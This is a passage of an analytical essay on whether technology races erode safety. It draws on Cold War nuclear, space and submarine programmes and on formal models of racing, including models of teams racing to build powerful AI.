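The average career dose at Mayak was 20 to 30 times that at Hanford, and in the worst years the yearly dose was about 100 times as high. Soviet doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than 1,500 Mayak workers. The yearly Mayak figures come from a 1990 article by the Soviet nuclear official Boris Nikipelov and two colleagues. The career averages come from later studies of cancer in the two workforces, and the Mayak average is given as a range because dose reconstructions and the groups of workers studied differ.

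One incident at Mayak connects these doses directly to the race. In January 1949, seven months before the first Soviet bomb test, corrosion forced the plant to shut down its only reactor. The safer method was to drop the fuel into the pool below, but that would have damaged it, and the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to replace it. So workers pulled about 39,000 radioactive pieces out from above for reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, helped sort them and received a large dose. The managers knew the danger and accepted it to avoid losing months.

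Hurry alone cannot explain the difference between Mayak and Hanford, because the Americans hurried too. They built Hanford's first reactor in about a year during the war, when they feared a German bomb. But they had more uranium and far more money than the Soviets. The chemical company DuPont, which built and first ran the plant, also had long experience with dangerous factories. It put the separation process behind thick concrete and had workers operate it by remote control.

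Haste at Hanford harmed the plant's neighbours more than its workers. Used reactor fuel contains radioactive iodine, half of which decays every eight days, so waiting an extra forty days before dissolving the fuel cuts the iodine by a factor of 32. In 1945 the plant dissolved its fuel early to get plutonium sooner, and it released more than 500,000 curies of iodine into the air, according to a later official reconstruction. That was at least ten times as much as most estimates for the Windscale fire. Releases fell by more than four-fifths the following year as the plant waited longer. The people living downwind learned of the releases only in 1986. Mayak also harmed its neighbours by pouring waste into the Techa river, from which thousands of villagers drank.

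### Did followers cut more corners than leaders?

It is plausible that followers take more safety risks than leaders, since a follower may see extra risk as its only way to catch up. The Soviet Union was the follower in atomic bombs and missile submarines, and by 1967 in human spaceflight. It was also behind in intercontinental missiles in 1961, with four to the United States' 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. But the American safety record looks worse when accidents that had little to do with a deadline are included.

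| Field | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on the ground | R-16 explosion, 1960: 92 dead | Fire in a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas, 1965: 53 dead |
| Crewed spaceflight up to the Moon landing | 12 flights, one death | 21 flights, no deaths |
| Oxygen fires in crew training and tests | One death, 1961 | Three deaths, 1967 |
| Nuclear submarines, to 1963 | K-19, 1961: eight dead within weeks | USS Thresher, 1963: 129 dead |

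The spaceflight row, with one death in 33 flights, is too small to prove anything. If that death had been equally likely on any of the flights, there was a 36% chance it would have happened on a Soviet one. The result in the submarine row depends on which kind of accident is counted. Thresher sank during a deep dive, probably after a pipe burst, while no reactor accident has ever killed a sailor aboard a US Navy vessel. Only the radiation doses at Mayak and Hanford show a difference too large to be chance, and those two plants differed in many ways besides their place in the race.

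The political system is the most obvious rival explanation. Soviet managers could overrule a dissenter without answering to a newspaper or an opposition party. The Space Review lists three underlying causes of the Soyuz 1 accident, and suggests that the lack of room for dissent may have been the most important. If the system was to blame, the Soviet Union should have taken similar risks when it was ahead, and it did. In October 1964, while it still led in crewed firsts, it put three men into a capsule built for one. They had no room for spacesuits and no way to escape if the rocket failed during launch. The first spacewalk, five months later, went ahead without a fully successful test flight.

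Secrecy probably made things worse. The Soviet government told the public that Nedelin had died in an air crash, advised the victims' relatives to say the same, and admitted the truth only in 1989. It also hid the 1961 death of Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, in a chamber filled with oxygen-rich air. NASA had already commissioned research on oxygen fires and knew of several American ones, so it seems doubtful that knowing about Bondarenko's death would have helped it prevent the Apollo fire, though some writers have suggested it might have. Secrecy did more damage inside the Soviet Union, where engineers in one bureau often could not learn from accidents in another.

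Democracies also kept secrets. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full Windscale report, partly because he feared it would weaken the case for American cooperation, and the government released it only in 1988. Britain helps separate the effect of being behind from the effect of dictatorship, because it was a democracy that was behind. Radiation workers at Windscale received an average career dose of about 130 millisieverts, roughly five times the Hanford figure and well below the lowest Mayak estimate. One would expect this if both factors raised the risk. But Britain was also poorer than the United States, and its workers did different jobs over different decades.

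A country may also be wrong about its position in a race. In 1958 American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this fear drove the United States into a risky crash programme, while Soviet leaders, who knew the truth, moved more slowly. The R-16 disaster fits the claim about Soviet leaders badly, because the government telephoned the launch pad, which suggests that it was not comfortable with its missile programme.

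The historical record only weakly supports the claim that followers take more risks. Soviet programmes were more dangerous than American ones in several respects, but they were also dangerous when the Soviet Union led. Historians cannot test how each country would have behaved in the other's position, so later experiments on how followers behave are useful, even though the stakes are much smaller.

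### Why armed forces underrate accidents

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argues that armed forces put immense effort into preparing for hostile acts and far too little into preparing for mistakes. They justify better weapons mainly as a way to deter enemies, but deterrence, he writes, is "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents", since the threat of retaliation does not prevent equipment from failing.

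He also argues that technological superiority can make accidents more likely. New systems are complex and interact in ways their designers did not foresee. Other countries soon copy them, and he expects those countries to have lower safety standards and less money for safety. If one of them accidentally releases a pathogen or a computer virus, the leader may suffer as well. A leader that considers only its own safety measures will therefore underestimate the danger of its inventions.

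Nedelin's reported remark about nuclear war is an example of the attitude Danzig describes. He treated a launch-pad test as a battle, in which draining the rocket would mean defeat. But no enemy was attacking, and waiting would have meant losing one missile and a few weeks.

But military organisations can do better. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor programme for three decades, interviewed the officers who would operate his reactors and insisted on strict training. After losing Thresher, the US Navy created a system for certifying every part that keeps water out of a submarine. It has lost one submarine since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have the full certification. The Navy took these precautions while the United States was racing the Soviet Union under the sea.

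Danzig's prediction that followers will have lower standards fits Mayak, but he presents it as likely without testing it. He admits that nobody can estimate the overall risk reliably. He recommends designing systems so that failures do less damage, and working with opponents on accident reporting, shared controls and contingency plans. This cooperation means helping a rival run its programme more safely, which a government in a race may find hard to accept.

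### Accidents without a race

NASA lost two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard, when it was not racing another country to any milestone. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stiffen the rockets' rubber seals. NASA officials challenged them, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. In 2003 Columbia broke up on its way home because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

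The official inquiries into the Challenger and Columbia accidents both found that schedule pressure had contributed. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and wanted to fly 24 a year by 1990. Before Columbia's last flight, its managers were trying to deliver a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, a date NASA had largely imposed on itself to prove it could keep to a plan. Deadlines can therefore make a programme less safe even when it has no rival. Challenger is an imperfect example, because the shuttle was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites, but nobody feared that a week's delay would mean a national defeat.

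Some accidents happened when no rival was close behind and no deadline was pressing. At Los Alamos, the physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin received fatal doses of radiation while experimenting by hand with the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident was in August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's was in May 1946, when the United States still had a nuclear monopoly. Slotin was holding two halves of a metal shell apart with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped. He had done the experiment many times, and familiarity probably made him careless, as it later made NASA careless with oxygen.

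These cases show that serious accidents can happen without competition. They do not show that competition is harmless, because it is one of several sources of deadlines, and the deadlines it creates are hard to move. Soviet managers in 1967 could not make the Americans wait, whereas NASA could have delayed the space station by six months without asking anyone abroad.

Comparing accident rates does not settle the matter either. During the race to the Moon, one of the 33 crewed flights ended in death (about 3%), compared with two of the shuttle's 135 flights (about 1.5%). The one fatal flight of the race was Komarov's, and if his parachute had opened, the race would have had a better record than the shuttle. Counting NASA's ground fire makes the race's record look worse.

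No known dataset isolates the effect of racing on safety. Historians mostly study programmes in which something went badly wrong, which leaves out rushed programmes that were lucky. In November 1967, according to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, NASA planned to fly the Saturn V rocket three times without a crew before putting astronauts on it. The second flight had serious engine trouble. NASA still put a crew on the third, Apollo 8, and sent them into lunar orbit, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would send people around the Moon first. They came home safely in December 1968, so few people remember that NASA skipped a planned uncrewed test.

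A fair comparison would need many racing and non-racing programmes that used similar technology, with records of their near misses as well as their deaths. If 20% of programmes had a fatal accident when nobody was racing and 30% did when somebody was, a researcher would need nearly 300 programmes of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The great powers have run perhaps a few dozen programmes on the scale of Apollo or the atomic bomb, and governments hid some of the accidents for decades.

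## What did leaders lose when they slowed down for safety?

A competitor that stops to make its technology safer gives its rivals time. How much it loses depends on what the rivals do with that time, and on whether the rest of the project has to wait for the delayed work. The United States slowed down for safety at least four times during its races with the Soviet Union, and its scientific advisers urged it to do so on another occasion, over the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

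### The extra Mercury test

On 31 January 1961 NASA launched a chimpanzee named Ham on a Redstone, the rocket it planned to use for its first astronaut. The engine produced too much thrust, and Ham's capsule overshot its target by about 130 miles. It was taking in water when a helicopter reached it, but Ham survived. Von Braun, whose centre supplied the rocket, refused to put a man on it before another uncrewed flight. The astronauts and the flight director, Chris Kraft, were furious, according to AmericaSpace's *Chimps, ‘Pee-Sacks’ and Timid Germans* (2012). The uncrewed test on 24 March went perfectly. Gagarin orbited the Earth 19 days later, on 12 April, and NASA's first astronaut, Alan Shepard, did not fly until 5 May.

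Shepard blamed the extra test for the American loss. AmericaSpace's *‘We Had ‘Em By the Short Hairs’* (2016) quotes his complaint that the Americans had the race won and "gave it away". NASA also writes that the delay allowed the Soviet Union to go first.

But Shepard's capsule was late as well. American Spacecraft's *Part 3*, a copy of NASA's official history of the Mercury programme, gives 2 May as the earliest technically possible launch date. Technicians had to replace damaged and corroded fuel lines, repeat a simulated mission and correct other defects. NASA had other capsules, but it had spent months preparing this one to carry a person. Shepard's own rocket reached Florida only at the end of March.

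To beat Gagarin, NASA would have had to fly at least 24 days earlier than it did. Cancelling the test would probably not have saved that much time unless the capsule team had also worked faster. The team might have done so, since engineers have less reason to hurry when they know the rocket will not be ready. But the Soviet Union could have hurried too, as it had already flown its capsule successfully twice in March.

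If Shepard had flown before Gagarin, the United States would have put the first person in space, but the Soviet Union would still have put the first person into orbit. Shepard went up 116.5 miles and came straight back down, at a top speed of 5,180 miles an hour, according to NASA's *Operational Phase of Project Mercury*. Staying in orbit takes more than three times that speed. Losing the first also helped the American programme in one respect, because Gagarin's flight prompted Kennedy to look for a race he could win.

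The test added some safety, though it is hard to say how much. Kraft thought American space rockets were no more than 60% reliable when Shepard flew. Even a rocket that fails four times in ten will usually pass a single test, so one success proves little about overall reliability. But the engineers had changed particular parts after Ham's flight, and the test showed that those changes worked.

### Apollo after the fire

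NASA flew no astronauts for more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967. It gave the capsule a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced many of the materials that burned easily, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. The first crew flew the redesigned capsule in October 1968. Nine months later Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon, five months before Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline.

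The fire delayed the capsule by 20 months but the landing by less, probably by months rather than years, because the rocket and the lunar lander were also late. The Saturn V rocket first flew in November 1967, ten months after the fire. The lander first flew without a crew in January 1968 and with one in March 1969. Even if astronauts had flown the original capsule in February 1967, as planned, the lander would not have been ready. The fire did slow the rest of the programme somewhat, since NASA also had to remove flammable materials from the lander.

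Work on the other parts continued while the capsule was delayed. Kraft later said that NASA would not have reached the Moon in the 1960s without the fire, because the halt gave it time to fix problems it would otherwise have met in flight. This is weak evidence, because people who had lost three colleagues had reason to want some good to have come of it. But it is plausible, since a death in orbit in 1968 could have stopped the programme much closer to the deadline.

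NASA made up part of the lost time by skipping an uncrewed test of the Saturn V before Apollo 8, so a full account of the delay's harms should include the extra danger to that flight's crew.

The Soviet Union could not use the time either, because its own crewed flights stopped after Komarov died in April 1967. They resumed in October 1968, about two weeks after American crewed flights did. NASA could not have counted on this delay. In September 1968 an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft carried tortoises around the Moon and back, and American officials feared that cosmonauts would soon follow.

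### Submarines

When USS Thresher sank in April 1963, the US Navy had dozens of other submarines with similar pipes. It limited how deep they could dive rather than keeping them all in port, and then began the slow work of checking and replacing parts under a programme called SUBSAFE.

The shipyard had found warning signs in Thresher before she sailed. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) reports that she had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, the yard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard, so more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been. The Navy thinks at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Ice then probably blocked the pipes carrying the air needed to force water out of her ballast tanks and bring her back up.

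SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it return to the surface. The Navy certifies a submarine only if records show that the design, material, workmanship and tests for each of these parts met the standard. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule but can't waive a test to meet a deadline, because engineers outside the manager's control decide whether to allow exceptions to technical standards. A third office audits the work.

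Bradley (1999), in *Submiss*, reports that the Navy had spent more than $500 million on SUBSAFE by early 1967 and expected to need at least $200 million more. A total of $700 million comes to nearly $9 million for each of the 80 or so submarines that needed work, or a little under half the price of a standard overhaul at the time. A Navy study found that the average submarine spent about 40% of its time being repaired or refitted. If that applied to the whole fleet, only 48 of 80 submarines would be available at any moment. SUBSAFE did not cause all of this downtime, because nuclear submarines needed long overhauls anyway.

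The Navy was competing with the Soviet Union and fighting in Vietnam, and it wanted more submarines at sea. In 1966 it approved shorter overhauls that postponed some of the programme's safety work. USS Scorpion was one of the first submarines chosen. Bradley calls her 1967 overhaul the cheapest in the history of American nuclear submarines. It cost $3.2 million, including $2.3 million for her reactor, while a normal overhaul cost over $20 million. She left without a working emergency system for blowing her ballast tanks, and the Navy did not expect to certify her fully until 1974. She sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

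Nobody knows whether the postponed work would have saved Scorpion. The Navy's court of inquiry concluded that the postponement had nothing to do with the submarine's loss, and Sullivan agrees. Bradley suspects that water entered through the rubbish disposal unit and the submarine could not recover. A submariner who knew the ship, writing for the Naval Submarine League, rejects the claim that its safety systems were deficient and says they worked as designed. Other investigators have suspected a torpedo or the ship's battery, neither of which SUBSAFE covers.

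The programme's safety record is very good. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and has never lost a certified one. Early submarines were much cruder, so this comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect. But even in the 18 years from the end of the Second World War to the loss of Thresher, the Navy lost three, one every six years, and at that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. Better designs and training must account for some of the improvement. But in 2005, USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed, and her crew brought her to the surface with the kind of emergency system that Scorpion had lacked.

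The United States spent money and lost months at sea by slowing down for safety, but it kept its lead in submarine technology. American submarines remained quieter than Soviet ones for most of the Cold War. The Soviet fleet was larger, and having fewer submarines available might have hurt the United States in a long war. No such war happened, so the Navy avoided the most serious harm its caution could have caused.

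Success also weakened the programme. After a run of incidents in the 1980s, senior engineers found that people had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused nuclear weapons testing from November 1958 to September 1961. Their tests in the open air had spread radioactive fallout around the world, including strontium-90, which collects in children's bones. The three governments were negotiating a permanent ban but had not signed a treaty or agreed on inspections. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States felt free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb two months later.

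At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have been under way while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating a test ban. The United States held a small underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until late April 1962.

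Opponents of pauses cite this episode because a pause seems to reward the side that secretly prepares to end it. In 1961, outsiders could detect a large explosion but could easily miss the preparations for one. Kennedy drew a similar lesson and said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The actual loss to the United States was more limited. Neither side tested for 34 months, so the pause gave neither an advantage. The Soviet Union gained an advantage only by starting its large test series about eight months before the United States. Part of that gap was Kennedy's choice, since he was reluctant to add more fallout and still hoped for a treaty. In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79. But the Soviet Union did learn about very large bombs and the effects of high-altitude explosions, and American officials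 worried about what it had found out.

The American stockpile was so much larger than the Soviet one that eight months mattered little. In October 1961, in the middle of the Soviet test series, the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that after a Soviet surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union had used. Those eight months would have been much more alarming if the two stockpiles had been equal.

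The moratorium also hindered some safety work. American scientists were unsure whether certain warheads might produce a nuclear explosion if their ordinary explosives went off by accident, and full tests would have been the simplest way to find out. Eisenhower allowed Los Alamos to do secret experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. These experiments answered some of the questions without openly breaking the moratorium.

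When the Senate considered a treaty in 1963 that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, the American military chiefs asked for several safeguards, including that the United States stay ready to resume testing in the atmosphere. Staying ready costs money, but it shortens the head start a rival can gain by cheating. If a country needs eight months to prepare a series of tests and keeps half of that work done in advance, the rival's head start falls to four months. The same preparations can make a rival suspect that the country itself intends to cheat, so they work better alongside inspections.

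### What if the United States had held back on the hydrogen bomb?

In October 1949, a few weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. All eight members at the meeting, including the chairman, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, advised against it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected that a bomb with no upper limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide. President Truman overruled them in January 1950.

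The committee did not recommend a general slowdown. It wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic bombs for battlefield use, and tests of "boosting", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient. Six members favoured an unconditional American promise not to build a hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to link the promise to an invitation for other countries to join it, and pointed out that instruments could probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise.

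Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested its layered bomb in August 1953, as it did. In his scenario, the United States would have detected the test, learned from the fallout that the bomb used fusion, and started its own crash programme at once.

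The real American programme took 33 months from Truman's announcement to its first test of a two-stage bomb. A programme of similar length starting in August 1953 would have reached that test in the spring of 1956, and York put the latest likely date at April. He thought the United States might have finished up to seven months sooner, because by 1953 it would have had data from its boosting tests and much better computers than in 1950.

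| Case | First American two-stage test | First Soviet two-stage test | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, by 36 months |
| York's most probable case | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | United States, by roughly one to three years |
| York's worst plausible case | As late as April 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union, by up to 5 months |

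The two imagined cases differ only in the Soviet date. York thought the American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and that the fallout might have given them clues about how the design worked. He expected that they would have taken some years longer without the test. Soviet scientists later denied learning anything useful from the fallout. But they did not work out the two-stage design until 1954, so knowing that the Americans had found something better may still have helped.

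York accepted that in his worst plausible case the United States would have come second, but he argued that this would not have endangered it. In November 1952 the United States also tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, developed as a backup. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the bomb's energy. By York's estimate, the Soviet hydrogen bomb of November 1955 had about six times the energy of this fission bomb, so it would have destroyed a little over three times the area. Four of the fission bombs could therefore have done more damage than one of the Soviet bombs.

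The United States also had about fifteen times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1955, and retaliation with ordinary atomic bombs would already have been devastating. Turning a test device into a large stockpile usually takes several years, and American factories could produce weapons faster. York therefore considered a five-month lag in the first test unimportant.

York also thought that with a few years' delay, Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, might have agreed to do without the hydrogen bomb. He gave this much less than an even chance, but thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

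### What York's critics answer

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the Soviet layered bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. His account is strong evidence against the hope that the United States could have led by example. It weakens York's calculation less, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would continue.

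Critics can also object that York relied on figures nobody in Washington had in 1950. Early that year Brigadier General Herbert Loper warned that the Soviet stockpile might equal or exceed the American one. In fact, the Soviet Union had five bombs at the end of the year. Truman could not safely rely on a large margin if his own officers could not agree that it existed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him that the United States would be in an "intolerable position" if only the enemy had the hydrogen bomb.

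Events could also have gone worse for the United States than in York's worst plausible case. That case assumes that American scientists would have found the two-stage design about as quickly as they did, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not have the decisive idea until early 1951, after years of work on a design that failed. Los Alamos Science printed the physicist Hans Bethe's 1954 reply to a book that blamed other scientists for slow progress. Bethe argued that a bigger programme in the 1940s would not have helped much, because nobody knew what to build. If luck mattered that much, the search could have taken two years longer, putting the first American test in 1958, well over two years after the Soviet one.

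Missiles make such a delay more serious. The 500-kiloton fission bomb weighed almost four tonnes, while by the late 1950s the United States could build a hydrogen warhead of more than a megaton that weighed less than a tonne. The prospect of these light warheads was a major reason it gave long-range missiles top priority in 1955. In York's worst plausible case, American missiles might also have arrived later, while Soviet rockets were attracting the world's attention. The United States would probably still have been able to deter an attack with its far larger bomber force. But American leaders rushed into a crash missile programme when they wrongly believed they were behind, and they might have reacted just as badly to a real Soviet lead.

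York's conclusion about physical security is stronger than his critics admit, at least if the lag was a few months. He says less about fear, which would have depended on what each side believed.

### When delay was cheap

If the follower's pace does not change, a leader that delays part of its programme loses first place only if the delay is longer than its lead plus the slack, meaning the time that part has to spare before it holds up the rest. In York's worst plausible case, the lead is 36 months, there is no slack and the delay is 41 months, so the leader ends up five months behind. Apollo had a lot of slack because the lander and the rocket were also late, so the long halt to the capsule caused little overall delay.

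A competitor also has time to recover from a delay if the deadline is far off. NASA had nearly three years left before Kennedy's deadline when the Apollo 1 fire stopped its crewed flights. But when von Braun demanded his extra Mercury test, Gagarin's flight was only about ten weeks away, too soon for NASA to make up the lost time.

Forces in reserve limit what a rival can do by getting a new technology first, though they do not bring that technology any sooner. American atomic bombs would have done this in York's worst plausible case, and the existing stockpile did so when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Navy's depth limits helped in a similar way by letting it keep using its submarines while it repaired them.

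Britain had none of these advantages in the race for jet airliners. Its de Havilland Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before any American jet. Two Comets broke up in flight in early 1954, and Britain grounded the rest. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue around openings in the cabin, and a redesigned Comet did not enter service until October 1958, three weeks before the American Boeing 707. De Havilland sold fewer than 80 of the new Comets, while Boeing sold more than 800 707s. The Comet might have lost its lead anyway, because the 707 carried about twice as many passengers and Boeing had committed itself to building a jet before the accidents. But because of the grounding, de Havilland lost the years in which it could have sold its aircraft without a serious rival.

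## What do models and experiments predict about safety in a race?

Unlike a historian, a modeller can change the size of a lead or the hostility between two rivals while keeping everything else the same. But a model's predictions follow from its assumptions, so they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Does a follower try harder or give up?

The political scientist Vally Koubi published a model of military technology races in 1999. In the model, two states go through several stages of research towards a new weapon, and getting it first makes a state more secure and its rival less secure. At each stage they decide how much to spend, and a state that spends more is likely to finish the stage sooner. The model predicts that the follower will spend more as it falls further behind. Koubi compared this prediction with the American-Soviet race in missiles and missile defences, and thought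 the history broadly supported it.

Economists' models of patent races often give the opposite result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that a large gap can discourage the follower in these models. Whether it does depends on how much the follower gains by closing part of the gap. Suppose only the winner gets a prize, and a competitor's chance of winning is 50% when level, 20% when one stage behind and 5% when two stages behind. Catching up by one stage adds 30 percentage points for a follower one stage behind but only 15 for a follower two stages behind, so the follower tries less hard as the gap grows.

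Now suppose that being behind is itself dangerous, and that the danger grows faster than the gap. The harm to the follower is 1 if it is one stage behind, 4 if it is two behind and 9 if it is three behind. Catching up by one stage then reduces the harm by 1, 3 or 5, so the follower tries harder the further behind it is. Patent races are more like the first case, and races between hostile armies are more like the second.

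One rivalry is weak evidence for a general rule. The United States also rushed its missile programme when it mistakenly believed it was behind, so a state's spending depends on where it thinks it stands. And a follower that spends more isn't necessarily more dangerous, because it could spend the extra money on testing. Later models therefore let each competitor choose how safe to be.

### How a lead pays for safety

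*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It has the same trade-off as the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which built on it. A team's performance is its capability minus its safety level *s*, which is also the probability that its AI works safely if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

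Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It is willing to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

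*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full safety if Δ/*e* is greater than 1. In words, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

| | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2 | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% | Safety 0.2, disaster risk 80% |
| Lead of 0.4 | Safety 0.8, disaster risk 20% | Safety 0.4, disaster risk 60% |

Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would give the second team a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win. If two teams are exactly level, they choose no safety, and disaster is certain.

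The lead in this formula is an advantage in capability, measured in the same units as safety. Its length in time depends on how much capability a month of work adds. If a month adds 0.05, a lead of 0.2 equals four months.

The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the team with the better performance always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. The second is that winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader uses its entire lead to improve safety. A company whose profits grow with its lead would want to keep some of it.

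### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts. In one case they know nobody's capability, including their own. In another they know only their own, and in the last they know everybody's. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum means that capability matters more to the outcome and cutting safety matters less. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

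| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, teams that know neither team's capability choose full safety, because cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by only about five percentage points, which isn't worth the extra risk of disaster. When both capabilities are public, teams that are close know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so both cut drastically. Teams that are far apart have less reason to cut safety, but they would have chosen full safety without the information too.

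Adding teams usually increases the risk. In the first row, having five teams instead of two would raise it from 50% to 80% when nobody's capability is known. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Emery-Xu and colleagues got a more hopeful result by changing one assumption. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but can lose through bad luck. The odds depend on what they call decisiveness, *m*. A state whose performance is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)). With an advantage of 0.2, it has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 88% if *m* is 10, and near certainty if *m* is 50. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assumed that *m* is infinite, so the better performer always wins.

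In this version, when decisiveness is high, making every state's capabilities public is riskier than letting each state know only its own. Otherwise it is safer. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances even in a close race, so learning that a rival is far behind reduces risk more than learning that it is near increases it. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous. A race is decisive when everybody knows what to build, as with an improved version of an existing missile. The early search for a workable hydrogen bomb was less decisive, because years of effort led nowhere until somebody had the right idea.

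Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser's conduct matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. A safety measure benefits both states, but only the state that adopts it pays for it, so each invests too little.

Uncertainty about a rival can create a race. Albert Einstein, who helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, said afterwards that he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In this case, more information would have reduced the pressure to hurry.

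### When a follower gambles

In the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models, each side chooses only once. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. There are three levels of knowledge, and in each period a state has some chance of moving up one. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one it understands better. At the top level, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is again enmity, between 0 and 1.

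In a simplified version of the follower's choice, winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth minus the enmity. A follower that waits is certain to lose. If it deploys now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing. With an enmity of 0.3, deploying has an expected payoff of −0.38 and waiting has −0.3, so the follower waits. With an enmity of 0.6, deploying has −0.56 and waiting has −0.6, so it deploys. If its chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, deploying would have −0.65 and it would wait even at the higher enmity.

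The full model has the same pattern. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, the follower cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. This pattern depends on safer ways to use the technology emerging over time, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to wait.

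The model also shows how making a technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the states always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the follower holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too, and if the two become level they deploy only the weaker version. Reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore lead both states to deploy a more powerful version that they had been avoiding. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk.

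Stafford and colleagues assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour. Real governments may not, so the model describes a best case.

### When companies can slow down together

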